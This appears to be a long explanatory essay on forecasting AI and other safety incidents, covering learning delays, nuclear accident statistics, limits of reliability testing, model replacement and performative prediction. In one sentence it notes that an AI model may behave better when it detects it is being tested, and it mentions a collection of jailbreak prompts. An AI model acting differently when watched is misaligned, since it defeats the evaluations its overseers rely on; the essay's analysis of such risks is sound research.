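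The forecast rises after an incident and falls in quiet periods, as in a self-exciting process, even though no incident causes another. If an incident can also shock a careless company into becoming careful, it lowers the forecast only if the shock works more than 40% of the time. Below that, the evidence that the company is careless raises the forecast by more than the possible reaction lowers it. A forecaster who already knows the company well learns less from the incident, so the reaction matters more.

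### Delays in learning and forgetting

The models described so far assume that developers start reacting as soon as an incident happens. System-dynamics models, which simulate how quantities such as knowledge build up and decline, can include a delay before the reaction.

Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, assumes that an organisation takes 6 weeks to investigate an incident and 16 weeks to carry out corrective actions, and forgets 10% of its lessons every week. If L is the stock of lessons, then:

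change in L per week = new lessons − 0.1L

In one simulation of Cooke's model, no incidents occur for 50 weeks. Half of the remaining lessons from earlier incidents are lost about every seven weeks, until less than 1% remain. Cooke assumes that the severity of the next incident is inversely proportional to the corrective actions taken, so potential severity rises more than fiftyfold. Incidents then start to occur once a week. Under Cooke's equations, severity keeps rising for about another week and then takes roughly three more months to fall by half, because corrective actions lag behind incidents.

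In this model, corrective actions directly reduce the severity of incidents but affect their number only indirectly, through people's commitment to safety. Expected loss is the number of incidents times their average severity, so a company could become much safer while its incident count stayed the same, and a forecast of the failure rate alone would not show the improvement.

Cooke also simulated the Westray coal mine in Canada, where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992. Without a system for learning from incidents, losses fall at first, so managers think things are improving. Incidents then accelerate as production takes priority over safety. The mine does better with even a weak learning system. This benefit follows from the model's assumptions, and Cooke acknowledges that there was little or no empirical evidence on whether such systems work.

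In Liu and Triantis's simulation, knowledge lags behind attention to safety, so it keeps growing after that attention begins to fade. The company is therefore safest some time after a serious error, not immediately after it.

When Liu and Triantis let attention respond to the chance of an error, the modeled company swings between learning and forgetting, and the swings shrink until it settles at a steady level. Liu and Triantis expect real companies to keep swinging because new errors keep disturbing them.

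Even a simple delay in the reaction can change a forecast substantially. In the coal-mine example, the chance of a second failure within a year is 14% if the reaction is immediate, but 63% if the system was at its normal rate and the fix takes a year to arrive. Two failures close together could therefore be mistaken for self-excitation, or for a company ignoring the first failure, when a successful fix was on its way. The coal industry's slow response to disasters shows that such delays are realistic.

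### How many incidents would it take to choose a model?

To compare models, analysts usually calculate the likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the recorded incidents. Rasmussen gives the formula for incidents at times t₁ to tₙ in a record of length T:

L = λ(t₁) × … × λ(tₙ) × exp(−∫λ(s)ds)

The integral runs from 0 to T. A model scores well if its intensity was high when incidents happened and low the rest of the time.

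If the self-correcting example is true and the analyst even knows b and c, each incident favours the true model over a constant rate by a factor of only about 1.16 on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 20 incidents, or 17 years. In the coal-mine example the factor is higher, about 1.3, but failures are rarer. Reaching the same odds would take about 11 failures and 36 years, even though the reaction is as strong as 85%.

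Analysts must also estimate the parameters, which makes the task harder. Ogata and Vere-Jones (1984), in *Inference for earthquake models*, showed that the usual significance thresholds are wrong for testing self-correction against a Poisson process. An analyst can instead simulate many records at a constant rate and count how often they look as self-correcting as the real one.

Estimating the rate from the same record can make events look self-correcting when they are not. In *On rescaled Poisson processes and the Brownian bridge*, Schoenberg (2002) took events from a Poisson process, which has no memory, and rescaled time by the rate estimated from those events. The result had surprisingly strong self-correcting behaviour. This happens because the total is fixed, so more events early in the record mean fewer later. If the analyst fixes the invoice company's total at eight incidents, for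 example, six in the first half of the year leave exactly two for the second half.

### Reaction, drift or differences between systems?

As with the munitions workers' accidents, more data will not always settle the question. Suppose a program starts with a random number of faults, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20. Each fault causes failures at a rate of 0.1 a month, and engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. Every fix works, so each one makes the failure rate lower than it would otherwise have been.

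Yet the failures follow Goel and Okumoto's formula exactly, and the numbers of failures in different months are independent. A month with many failures means engineers removed many faults, but it also suggests that the program had more faults at the start. The two effects cancel, so the record of failures is the same as if the program had improved on a schedule unrelated to its failures.

Other patterns are also ambiguous:

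| Pattern in the record | Reaction to incidents | Drift | Differences between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents become rarer | Each fix removed a cause | Scheduled releases improved the product | The riskiest customers left |
| Incidents come in clusters | One error led to others | Fraudsters were active for a few weeks | Some sessions were much harder than others |
| The rate falls after an incident, then rises | People took care, then relaxed | Fraud has a busy season each year | Fixed differences can't produce the rise |

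The last row describes the pattern that would best support a reaction followed by relaxation, but fixed differences between systems can hide it. In a group where half the systems follow the coal-mine example and half follow the same pattern at a tenth of the rate, each system's rate rises nearly sevenfold between a failure and the end of five quiet years. But most of the higher-rate systems fail again before then, so the lower-rate ones dominate the group that is still quiet. If equal numbers of both types had just failed, the average rate in the quiet group would rise less than threefold over the five years.

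When an analyst combines many AI products because one product has too few incidents, the differences between the products distort the result. The analyst can give each product its own background rate, but that rate is hard to estimate for a product with only one or two incidents.

Extra variation also makes trends harder to detect. At Waymo, the variance of monthly disengagements was about twice what a Poisson model predicts. Before Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the downward trend was 1.9 times its standard error, close to the usual threshold for significance, and afterwards it was 1.3 times. They suggest that clustered months, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes could explain the extra variation, and each would require a different model.

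Information beyond incident dates can help. For errors within a session, researchers can insert mistakes at random and see what follows, as in the experiment with AI models. They can't ethically cause real fraud to see how a company reacts, but they can sometimes use a similar comparison that arises by chance. If two companies use the same invoice agent with the same flaw, and a fraudster happens to exploit it at only one of them, comparing the companies' later precautions and failures would show how much the incident itself changed.

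## What does a good record say about rare disasters?

An industry can learn to prevent its common failures without making disasters much less likely. Nuclear power is a good test case because operators have changed their reactors and procedures after major accidents since the 1950s. Everyday failures and moderate losses became rarer, but the worst accidents are too rare for the record to show whether they also became less likely. A few months of running an AI model without a disaster provides even less evidence about how likely one is.

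### Smaller typical losses, but a heavy tail

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 that each killed somebody or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated each event's total cost in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, and added $6 million for each death. They based most of their analysis on events that cost at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unrecorded.

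The number of these costly events per plant fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then levelled off. The estimated current rate is 0.002 to 0.003 events per plant per year, or about one a year among the 388 reactors then operating. Separate trends before and after Chernobyl fit the data better than one steady decline. But the rate was already falling before 1986, so we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement was a reaction to the disaster.

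Typical losses shrank earlier. The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. The median loss was $283 million in the 44 costly events before 1980 and $77 million in the 59 after. The largest losses did not shrink in the same way. Since 1980 the losses have had a heavy tail, which means that enormous losses are not much rarer than large ones. The researchers describe them with a Pareto distribution:

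P(loss > x) = (x/u)^(−α)

Here u is the smallest loss in the analysis, $20 million, and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With their estimate of 0.55, each tenfold increase in the loss threshold multiplies the share of events above it by 10^(−0.55), or about 0.28. About 28% of costly events would exceed $200 million, 8% would exceed $2 billion and 2% would exceed $20 billion.

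A loss ten times as large is only 3.5 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the expected loss than the one before. With no upper limit on losses, the expected loss is infinite. If the index were 2, a loss ten times as large would be 100 times as rare, and the largest losses would add little to the expected loss.

Real damage must have a limit, and the expected loss depends heavily on that limit. The expected loss is $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, which cost about $166 billion, and $5.5 billion a year if the limit is ten times higher.

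Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the safety changes after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents but led to occasional extreme ones. The evidence that they led to extreme accidents is weak, because only Chernobyl and Fukushima cost more than $20 billion. If the 44 costly events before 1980 had each carried the same risk of a disaster that size as the later ones (2 in 59), there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none, so disasters may have been just as likely before 1980.

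The fall in the median is better established, though part of it could come from fuller reporting. The researchers think the industry became safer and more open about small events after Three Mile Island, and extra reports of small losses would lower the median even if nothing else changed. They also chose 1980 as the dividing line after noticing a change there, which makes the difference look more significant than it is.

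### What did Chernobyl cost?

The loss data are least certain for the accidents that matter most. In March 2016, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) put the cost of Chernobyl at about $32 billion. Six months later, the team's list put it at $259 billion, according to *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016). Fukushima made up nearly 60% of all losses in the 2015 data, but with the new figures Chernobyl accounts for about half and Fukushima for a third.

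The tail is heavy under either figure, since one or two accidents cost more than all the others combined. Forecasts of the next disaster are much less stable. The 2015 paper gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, while the March 2016 article puts that period at 65 to 150 years, with a standard error of about 50%. The 50-year estimate combines the highest event rate with an even heavier tail for losses above $1.1 billion. With an index of 0.55 throughout, the Pareto formula gives about 85 to 130 years.

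Costs also depend on decisions made after an accident. A government that evacuates a wider area raises the cost without changing how much radiation the reactor released. Measuring the radiation instead avoids this problem. The four largest releases were much larger than the pattern among smaller ones would predict, but that result comes from only 15 events.

### Counting core melts, accidents or outages

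Other researchers counted different events and got different answers about learning. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, found four core melts in power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years, or about one per 3,700. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548.

They counted the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident, because the same tsunami caused all three, and left out military and experimental reactors. Counting them separately would raise the rate to one per 2,500 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000 to 5,000.

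These rates are much higher than an official US study predicted in 1975. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the chance of four or more worldwide by the end of 2011 would be only 0.7%. But the study was about US reactors, and only Three Mile Island happened in the US. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one US core melt by 2011 would have been 17%, so the US record alone doesn't refute the prediction.

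Four core melts are too few to show learning, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at lesser accidents, using one list from the *Guardian* newspaper and another from Sovacool. The *Guardian* list had 16 accidents at power plants, and their rate was about 0.001 per reactor-year with no significant trend. Leaving out a single accident in 1957 changed the estimated trend from slightly falling to slightly rising.

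Sovacool's list of 99 accidents did show learning. The accident rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while the industry's operating experience grew about 150-fold. On the learning curve used for mines and airlines, the rate would have fallen by about 12% with each doubling of experience.

The two results are compatible, because the *Guardian* list is too short to reveal learning at the speed found in Sovacool's list. The standard error of the *Guardian* trend is as large as the effect in Sovacool's list.

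Sovacool's list also has problems. The US had 54 of the 99 accidents but only a quarter of the reactor-years, so either US plants were less safe or people recorded their accidents more thoroughly. Accidents of all kinds were only about 15 times as common as core melts, and Rose and Sweeting suspect that many smaller ones are missing. Wheatley and colleagues built on an earlier version of the same data, so their results are not independent confirmation.

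Learning is easiest to see in the most common failures. Unplanned outages at US nuclear plants became substantially less likely after the safety programme that followed Three Mile Island.

| Event | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Unplanned outages at US plants | Substantially less likely after Three Mile Island |
| Accidents on Sovacool's list | Down from 0.010 to 0.004 per reactor-year, 1963–2010 |
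| Accidents on the *Guardian* list | No trend found, but too few to rule one out |
| Losses of at least $20 million | Sharp drop after Chernobyl, then roughly stable |
| Core melts | Too few to tell |

Fewer outages should prevent some disasters. Most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts extreme stress on a plant's equipment. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, note that severe accidents often follow anomalies and smaller incidents. But preventing outages helps only with disasters that start in a similar way. Better emergency instructions and simulators, for example, did not stop a tsunami from disabling the cooling at Fukushima.

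Some nuclear experts go further and argue that past accidents can't be used to estimate risk at all, because the industry fixes each weakness and the next accident happens at a different kind of plant. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find regular patterns in losses even though their clients keep learning. That is a good reply for losses that happen every year, but there is little pattern to find in disasters that happen a few times a century.

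### How much does a quiet period after a fix prove?

Suppose a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 trips. The developer installs a fix, and the next 10,000 trips are clean. If the fix did nothing, the chance of that clean record would be (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 37%. It takes about 30,000 clean trips to bring that chance below 5%. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses often enough for a few months of records to be informative, but a rarer failure would need a far longer record.

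Even 30,000 trips without a failure don't show that the fix removed the problem. If the fix only halved the failure rate, there would still be a 22% chance of a run that long with no failures.

A forecaster can combine the clean trips with an earlier belief about the fix. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this kind of calculation for software that may have no faults at all. If p is the initial probability that the fix is perfect, q is the failure rate per trip if it did nothing, and n is the number of clean trips, then:

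P(perfect after n clean trips) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n)

With q at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Initial belief in a perfect fix | After 10,000 clean trips | After 30,000 clean trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Someone who gave the fix a 50% chance of being perfect should raise that only to 73% after the first 10,000 clean trips, and someone who started at 10% should still think it probably isn't perfect.

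The formula assumes that a fix either works completely or does nothing. Suppose the forecaster adds a third possibility, that the fix removes 90% of failures, and starts with all three equally likely. After 30,000 clean trips, the chance that the fix did nothing is down to 3%, but the chance that it only partly worked is 41%, and ruling that out would take many more clean trips.

The trips must also be independent. If they come in groups of ten on the same road in the same weather, and all ten would go wrong together, then 10,000 trips count as only 1,000 separate tests. A useless fix would pass them all 90% of the time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues for including doubts about independence in the calculation, so that the final claim stays cautious.

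### The limits of testing

Some systems have to be so reliable that no practical test could show they meet the requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement for critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

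They derive a simple rule for an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that the system will run for another t₀ hours without failing is therefore 50%. To get a 50% chance of a billion clean hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion clean hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another million is 0.1%.

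An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but nearly all of that confidence comes from those reasons, not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked at several sources of such reasons and found none strong enough. One is the developer's past success. If all n products made with a method have succeeded, and we know nothing else about the method, the chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

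Repeated debugging doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Reliability-growth formulas usually assume that every fix works, but a bad fix can add a new fault worse than the old one. The researchers argue that developers can be confident a fix hasn't done this only if they run the software for a long time afterwards.

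In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and find that it still holds. They deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but as these tests get longer, the main doubt shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether it detects every failure. An AI model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

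### Does the old version's record count?

If the new version of a system is better than the old one, the old one's record seems worth using. Regulators often reason this way. French railway law requires any change to leave a system at least as safe as before, and some medical devices can be sold in the US if they are substantially equivalent to an existing one.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such reasoning can support. They calculated the highest failure probability consistent with a few beliefs that an assessor can justify with evidence. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on no more than 1 task in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse.

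| Clean tasks completed by the new version | Worst-case failure probability per task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The figure starts at 11% because the new version might be worse than the old one by any amount. A few clean tasks rule out a version that fails constantly. But no number of clean tasks can bring the figure below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old version was better than that.

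To get a lower worst case, the assessor needs to know more about the old version. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that it never fails, 10,000 clean tasks reduce the worst case to 0.0037%. That belief might be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a power plant, but hardly for a large AI model.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a method that seems cautious. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might start with the old version's range of plausible failure rates and update it with the new version's test results. In one of their examples, the old version's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After the new version completes 100,000 tasks without failure, this method gives it an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000, but the worst case is about 1 in 38,000.

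The method is too optimistic because knowing only that the new version is "no worse" than the old one leaves open how much better it is. If the old version was poor, the new one might be just good enough to pass the test, so passing is weaker evidence than the assessor thinks.

A later paper, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), extends the approach to systems described as "proven in use". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a deliberately cautious analysis can make a self-driving car look safer than it is if the record lacks detail, for example if the log lists four failures without recording whether the safety monitor braked needlessly or missed a danger.

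An old record can also mislead when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Engineers reused a guidance component from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new rocket would be no more demanding. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost.

### AI models that last a few months

AI developers often replace a model before its record is long enough to provide much evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the invoice company changes its agent's model every four months, after about 670,000 invoices. If ordinary fraud occurred four times per million invoices under the last model, a new model that was no better would have a 7% chance of a clean record. For a disaster that happens once in 10 million invoices, the chance would be 94%. The company would need 30 million clean invoices to bring that below 5%, which would take 15 years and 45 models.

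The company could add up the records of successive models only if each was at least as safe as the one before. If it is 90% sure of this at each change, and the changes are independent, it can be only 59% sure that none of the first five changes made the model less safe. It can be more confident about a small correction to one payment rule than about a newly trained model, which may behave differently on tasks that nobody meant to change. Customers may also give a more capable model harder work, so the system and its surroundings would both change, whereas in the Ariane case only the surroundings did.

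A large developer may handle 30 million tasks in a day, but most of them give the model no chance to cause a disaster. If only one task in a million gives it access to systems where it could cause one, 100 million clean tasks include 100 relevant tests. A model that caused a disaster in 3% of such tests would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

If all ten of a developer's past releases were safe, the next one would have a 92% chance of being safe. But a few months of use can't show that each of the ten was safe from rare disasters.

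Developers can limit the harm while they gather evidence. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) discusses "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which the developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as use without incidents accumulates. Each new model would need a period of limited use, at least for tasks where the old model's record is a poor guide.

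Another approach is to design the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK guidelines under which a nuclear plant's designers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate protection.

For the invoice agent, that protection could be a limit on how much money it can send to any new account. Suppose its losses start at $1,000 and have the same tail index as nuclear accidents, 0.55. The average loss per fraud would be about $101,000 with a limit of $5 million and about $12,000 with a limit of $50,000. The company can rely on that reduction from the first day it uses a new model, provided the limit is in software the agent can't change and a fraudster can't get around it by opening several accounts.

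## How should a forecast allow for reactions?

The invoice company can limit what its agent pays without a forecast, but it needs one to budget for losses and decide how many people should check payments. If it extends last year's count of failures, it assumes that those failures won't change anyone's behaviour. Most published forecasts of AI incidents either rest on this assumption or allow for a response without explaining how it would work. A forecaster can do better by naming the expected responses, giving probabilities for how well they will work, and deciding in advance how to score the result.

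### Projecting the OECD's count to 2030

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projects the OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents and hazards, using data from January 2018 to October 2024. The count averaged about 20 in 2018 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper uses exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight, to produce three scenarios.

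| Scenario | Assumed response | Monthly count by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | AI adoption continues unchecked | Could exceed 2,500 |
| Average case | Regulation slows growth without stopping it | About 1,000 |
| Best case | Strong oversight | Falls after 2025, possibly below the 2024 level |

The response appears only in the scenario's label. The researchers don't estimate how much any particular rule would lower the count or how likely each scenario is. The labels could also mislead, because the count could pass 2,500 under strict rules if people used AI much more or reported more of its failures.

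The monitor has recently grown at about the rate that the average case predicts for 2030. The OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,660 on December 5, or roughly 1,000 more a month. Growth was slower after November 21, at about 840 a month. A steady percentage rise from 500 a month in late 2024 to 2,500 at the start of 2030 would put the monthly count at about 930 now, so the worst case seems closest so far.

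But this comparison is unreliable because the OECD changed its method in November 2024, just after the researchers' data end. According to the OECD's methodology, language models now classify the events, and the OECD has been using them to reclassify older ones too, so some of the recent growth could be old events. The change may also help explain why Stanford HAI gives the monitor's peak as 435 incidents, in January 2026, when the older data had reached 844 two years earlier. The older figure also includes hazards, which explains part of the gap.

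Cebrian and colleagues examined one response more directly, using a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts (messages written to get around a model's safeguards) from December 2022 to December 2023. The number of new prompts fell after a June 2023 update to ChatGPT made jailbreaking harder. They compared this fall with a projection of the earlier rise.

Comparing outcomes with and without a fix is the right idea, but only one of them happened. The rise might have ended without the update, and some people may have moved their prompts to places the collection didn't cover.

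Their paper also simulates how regulators handle reports of AI risks. The simulated reports arrive at constant average rates of 25 a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. If regulators deal with expert reports first, ordinary users may stop reporting. A regulator's response can therefore change the number of reports without changing the failure rate.

### A forecast that cannot fall

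Another forecast, made before the 2025 data were complete, uses yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. It fits a Poisson regression in which the expected count can grow by a percentage each year, and it lets the growth rate change after 2021. Its median rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030.

The 2025 forecast was too low, since Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents. The model had also been too low when its creators tested it on earlier years:

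| Year | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 |

Four misses in the same direction are weak evidence of a systematic error, because if each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would miss in the same direction one time in eight.

The 2026 forecast looks reasonable so far. Atherton reports that the database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. The numbering implies another 109 from February to April. The total is 365 in nine months, or about 490 a year, compared with a forecast of 438. However, many of these incidents happened before 2026, and editors will add more 2026 incidents later.

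This forecast does not allow for responses that reduce incidents. The forecasters did not let the yearly total fall in the first forecast year, or let the count fall in any category. They acknowledged that this could overstate the number of incidents if new policies worked quickly. They also did not model future policies, although they expected EU rules to increase reporting at first and reduce severe failures later.

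The range for 2030 is also probably too narrow. In tests of forecasts one year ahead, the width of the 90% intervals averaged about 1.7 times the count. The width of the 2030 interval is only about 0.66 times its median, even though 2030 is much further ahead. The reported 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030 is relative to the 215 incidents recorded for 2024. Relative to the 362 recorded for 2025, the increase would be about 3.5- to 7-fold.

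Forecasting AI incidents is still new. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) describes incident analysis as "nascent in AI safety", although forecasting is well established in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping. The paper leaves open which methods from those fields would work for AI. TIME reports that researchers are already borrowing techniques from disease surveillance to interpret noisy media reports.

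### When a new policy changes old patterns

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a pattern in past data can fail after a change of policy. People choose what to do partly by considering the policy they face, so a new policy can change their choices and the patterns those choices produced. A simplified version of the argument is:

y = F(x, θ(λ), ε)

Here y stands for the outcome, x for the current conditions and ε for chance. The parameters θ describe how people behave, and they depend on the policy λ, so an analyst who estimates them under one policy can't assume they will stay the same under another.

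The standard example is inflation. In some periods, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the reduction in unemployment can disappear.

Suppose the invoice company's records show that raising customers' payment limits by $10,000 adds one fraud a year. The company collected these data when customers bore the losses themselves and so checked large payments carefully. If the company now promises to refund every fraud, customers may check less, and the same increase could add three frauds a year.

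Lucas's argument allows some past patterns to hold after a policy changes, and others to change only a little. After the refund policy starts, a forecaster can keep the old estimate of how often the software misreads a clearly printed account number, because that rate doesn't depend on who pays for mistakes. How often a customer notices the error might depend on who pays, so the forecaster should look for new evidence on that rate.

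### When a forecast changes the outcome

People can also react to the forecast itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A warning about AI failures would more often have the opposite effect, because people may act to prevent them.

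Their definitions use a model with parameters θ. D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that results when people act on the model's predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, or penalty for error, when the outcome is Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the outcomes that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if it produces outcomes on which no other model would have a lower average loss. In symbols, θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z is drawn from D(θ*). Retraining a stable model on the outcomes it produces would return the same model.

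Developers often retrain a model whenever its predictions become less accurate. In this framework, each retraining chooses the θ that minimises the average loss on outcomes drawn from D(θₜ), where θₜ is the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if three conditions hold and ε < γ/β:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in θ at least as much as a quadratic with curvature γ.
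- The loss is β-jointly smooth. Its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β times any change in θ, and by at most β times any change in Z.
- The outcomes are ε-sensitive. If θ changes by a distance d, the distribution of outcomes moves by at most εd. The researchers measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When the forecast is a single number scored by its squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is below 1, meaning that outcomes must change by less than the forecast does.

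Suppose the invoice company publishes a forecast of incidents per million invoices, and customers take more care when the forecast is high. The company uses the latest incident rate as its next forecast. In the table, both reactions have a stable forecast of 4, and the company's first forecast is 6.

| Forecast | Each extra forecast incident prevents half an incident | Each extra forecast incident prevents one incident |
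|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 3 | 2 |
| After 2 updates | 4.5 | 6 |
| After 3 updates | 3.75 | 2 |
| After 4 updates | 4.125 | 6 |

With the weaker reaction, the forecasts settle at 4. With the stronger one, they swing between 6 and 2 forever.

In some cases, no stable forecast exists. Perdomo and colleagues describe an event that never happens if the forecast probability is at least 50% and always happens if it is lower. Repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 100% and 0%, and it is wrong each time. An AI developer that acted on every warning and relaxed after every reassuring forecast would produce the same pattern. A forecast of 50% has the smallest squared error, even though the event then never happens.

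A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecast matches the true probability. In another of the researchers' examples, raising the forecast chance of heads makes a biased coin more likely to land heads. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 62.5% heads is stable and correct. A forecast of 66.7% is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time, but its average squared error is smaller because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

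A stable forecast can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining settles on the forecast with the largest average error. This can happen because each retraining fits the latest outcomes without allowing for how the next forecast will change them. The problem is limited if outcomes barely react to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss also changes by at most L for each unit of change in the outcome, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one.

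These results don't fully cover the reactions in AI incident records because they depend on the assumption that the same forecasting model always leads to the same distribution of outcomes. But a company that has just had a serious failure may act on a warning it would have ignored a year earlier. With retraining, the forecasts could stabilize while the company is alert, then become inaccurate again as the memory of the failure fades.

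### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster can allow for both kinds of reaction in six steps:

1. Forecast exposure, the failure rate and the probability of reporting separately. An incident can change all three, sometimes in opposite directions.
2. State which responses the forecast assumes, who will make them and when. "The company requires a phone call for every change of bank details by January 1" can be checked later, but "safety improves" can't.
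3. Give one forecast with the response and one without it. If the response itself is uncertain, estimate its probability too.
4. Weight several models instead of choosing one. The weights should come mainly from knowledge of the system, because a short incident record can barely distinguish between models.
5. Widen the interval to reflect uncertainty about the fix, people's behaviour and the current failure rate, as well as chance.
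6. Update the forecast after each incident and each release, and after long quiet periods.

The forecaster should also consider who will read the forecast. An insurer's private estimate may not affect what the developer does, but a published warning about a named product could lead its developer to act. In the second case, the forecaster should label a forecast that assumes no response as a warning about what could happen, not as the most likely outcome.

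### The invoice company's next year

Suppose the invoice company's agent had 12 incidents in 3 million invoices last year. The company expects 6 million invoices next year, so it would expect 24 incidents if the failure rate and reporting stayed the same. It will install a fix on January 1. Its engineers think there is a 40% chance that the fix removes 80% of failures, a 40% chance that it removes 30%, and a 20% chance that it does nothing.

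| Effect of the fix | Probability | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 80% of failures | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Removes 30% of failures | 0.4 | 16.8 |
| Removes none | 0.2 | 24 |

The overall mean is 0.4 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 16.8 + 0.2 × 24 = 13.4. If the company treated the count as Poisson with this mean, its 90% interval would be 8 to 20 incidents. But if the engineers' probabilities are right, the count has only a 42% chance of falling in that interval, with a 36% chance of fewer than 8 incidents and a 22% chance of more than 20.

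The Poisson interval is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the fix's effect. The variance of the count is about 70. Chance accounts for only 13.4 of that, and the remaining 57 comes from not knowing which of the three effects the fix has. Weighting the three Poisson distributions by their probabilities gives a 90% interval of 2 to 27.

Even that interval assumes that last year's underlying rate was exactly four per million, but 12 incidents are compatible with rates from about two to seven per million. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the standard deviation from 8.4 to about 9.5.

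The engineers have also left out the chance that the fix makes things worse, as Waymo's routine update of August 2025 did. If they assigned a 10% chance to the fix doubling the failure rate, and scaled down the other probabilities to match, the mean would rise from 13.4 to 16.9 and the 90% interval would run from 2 to 48. A small chance of a harmful update can affect the upper limit more than any of the original possibilities.

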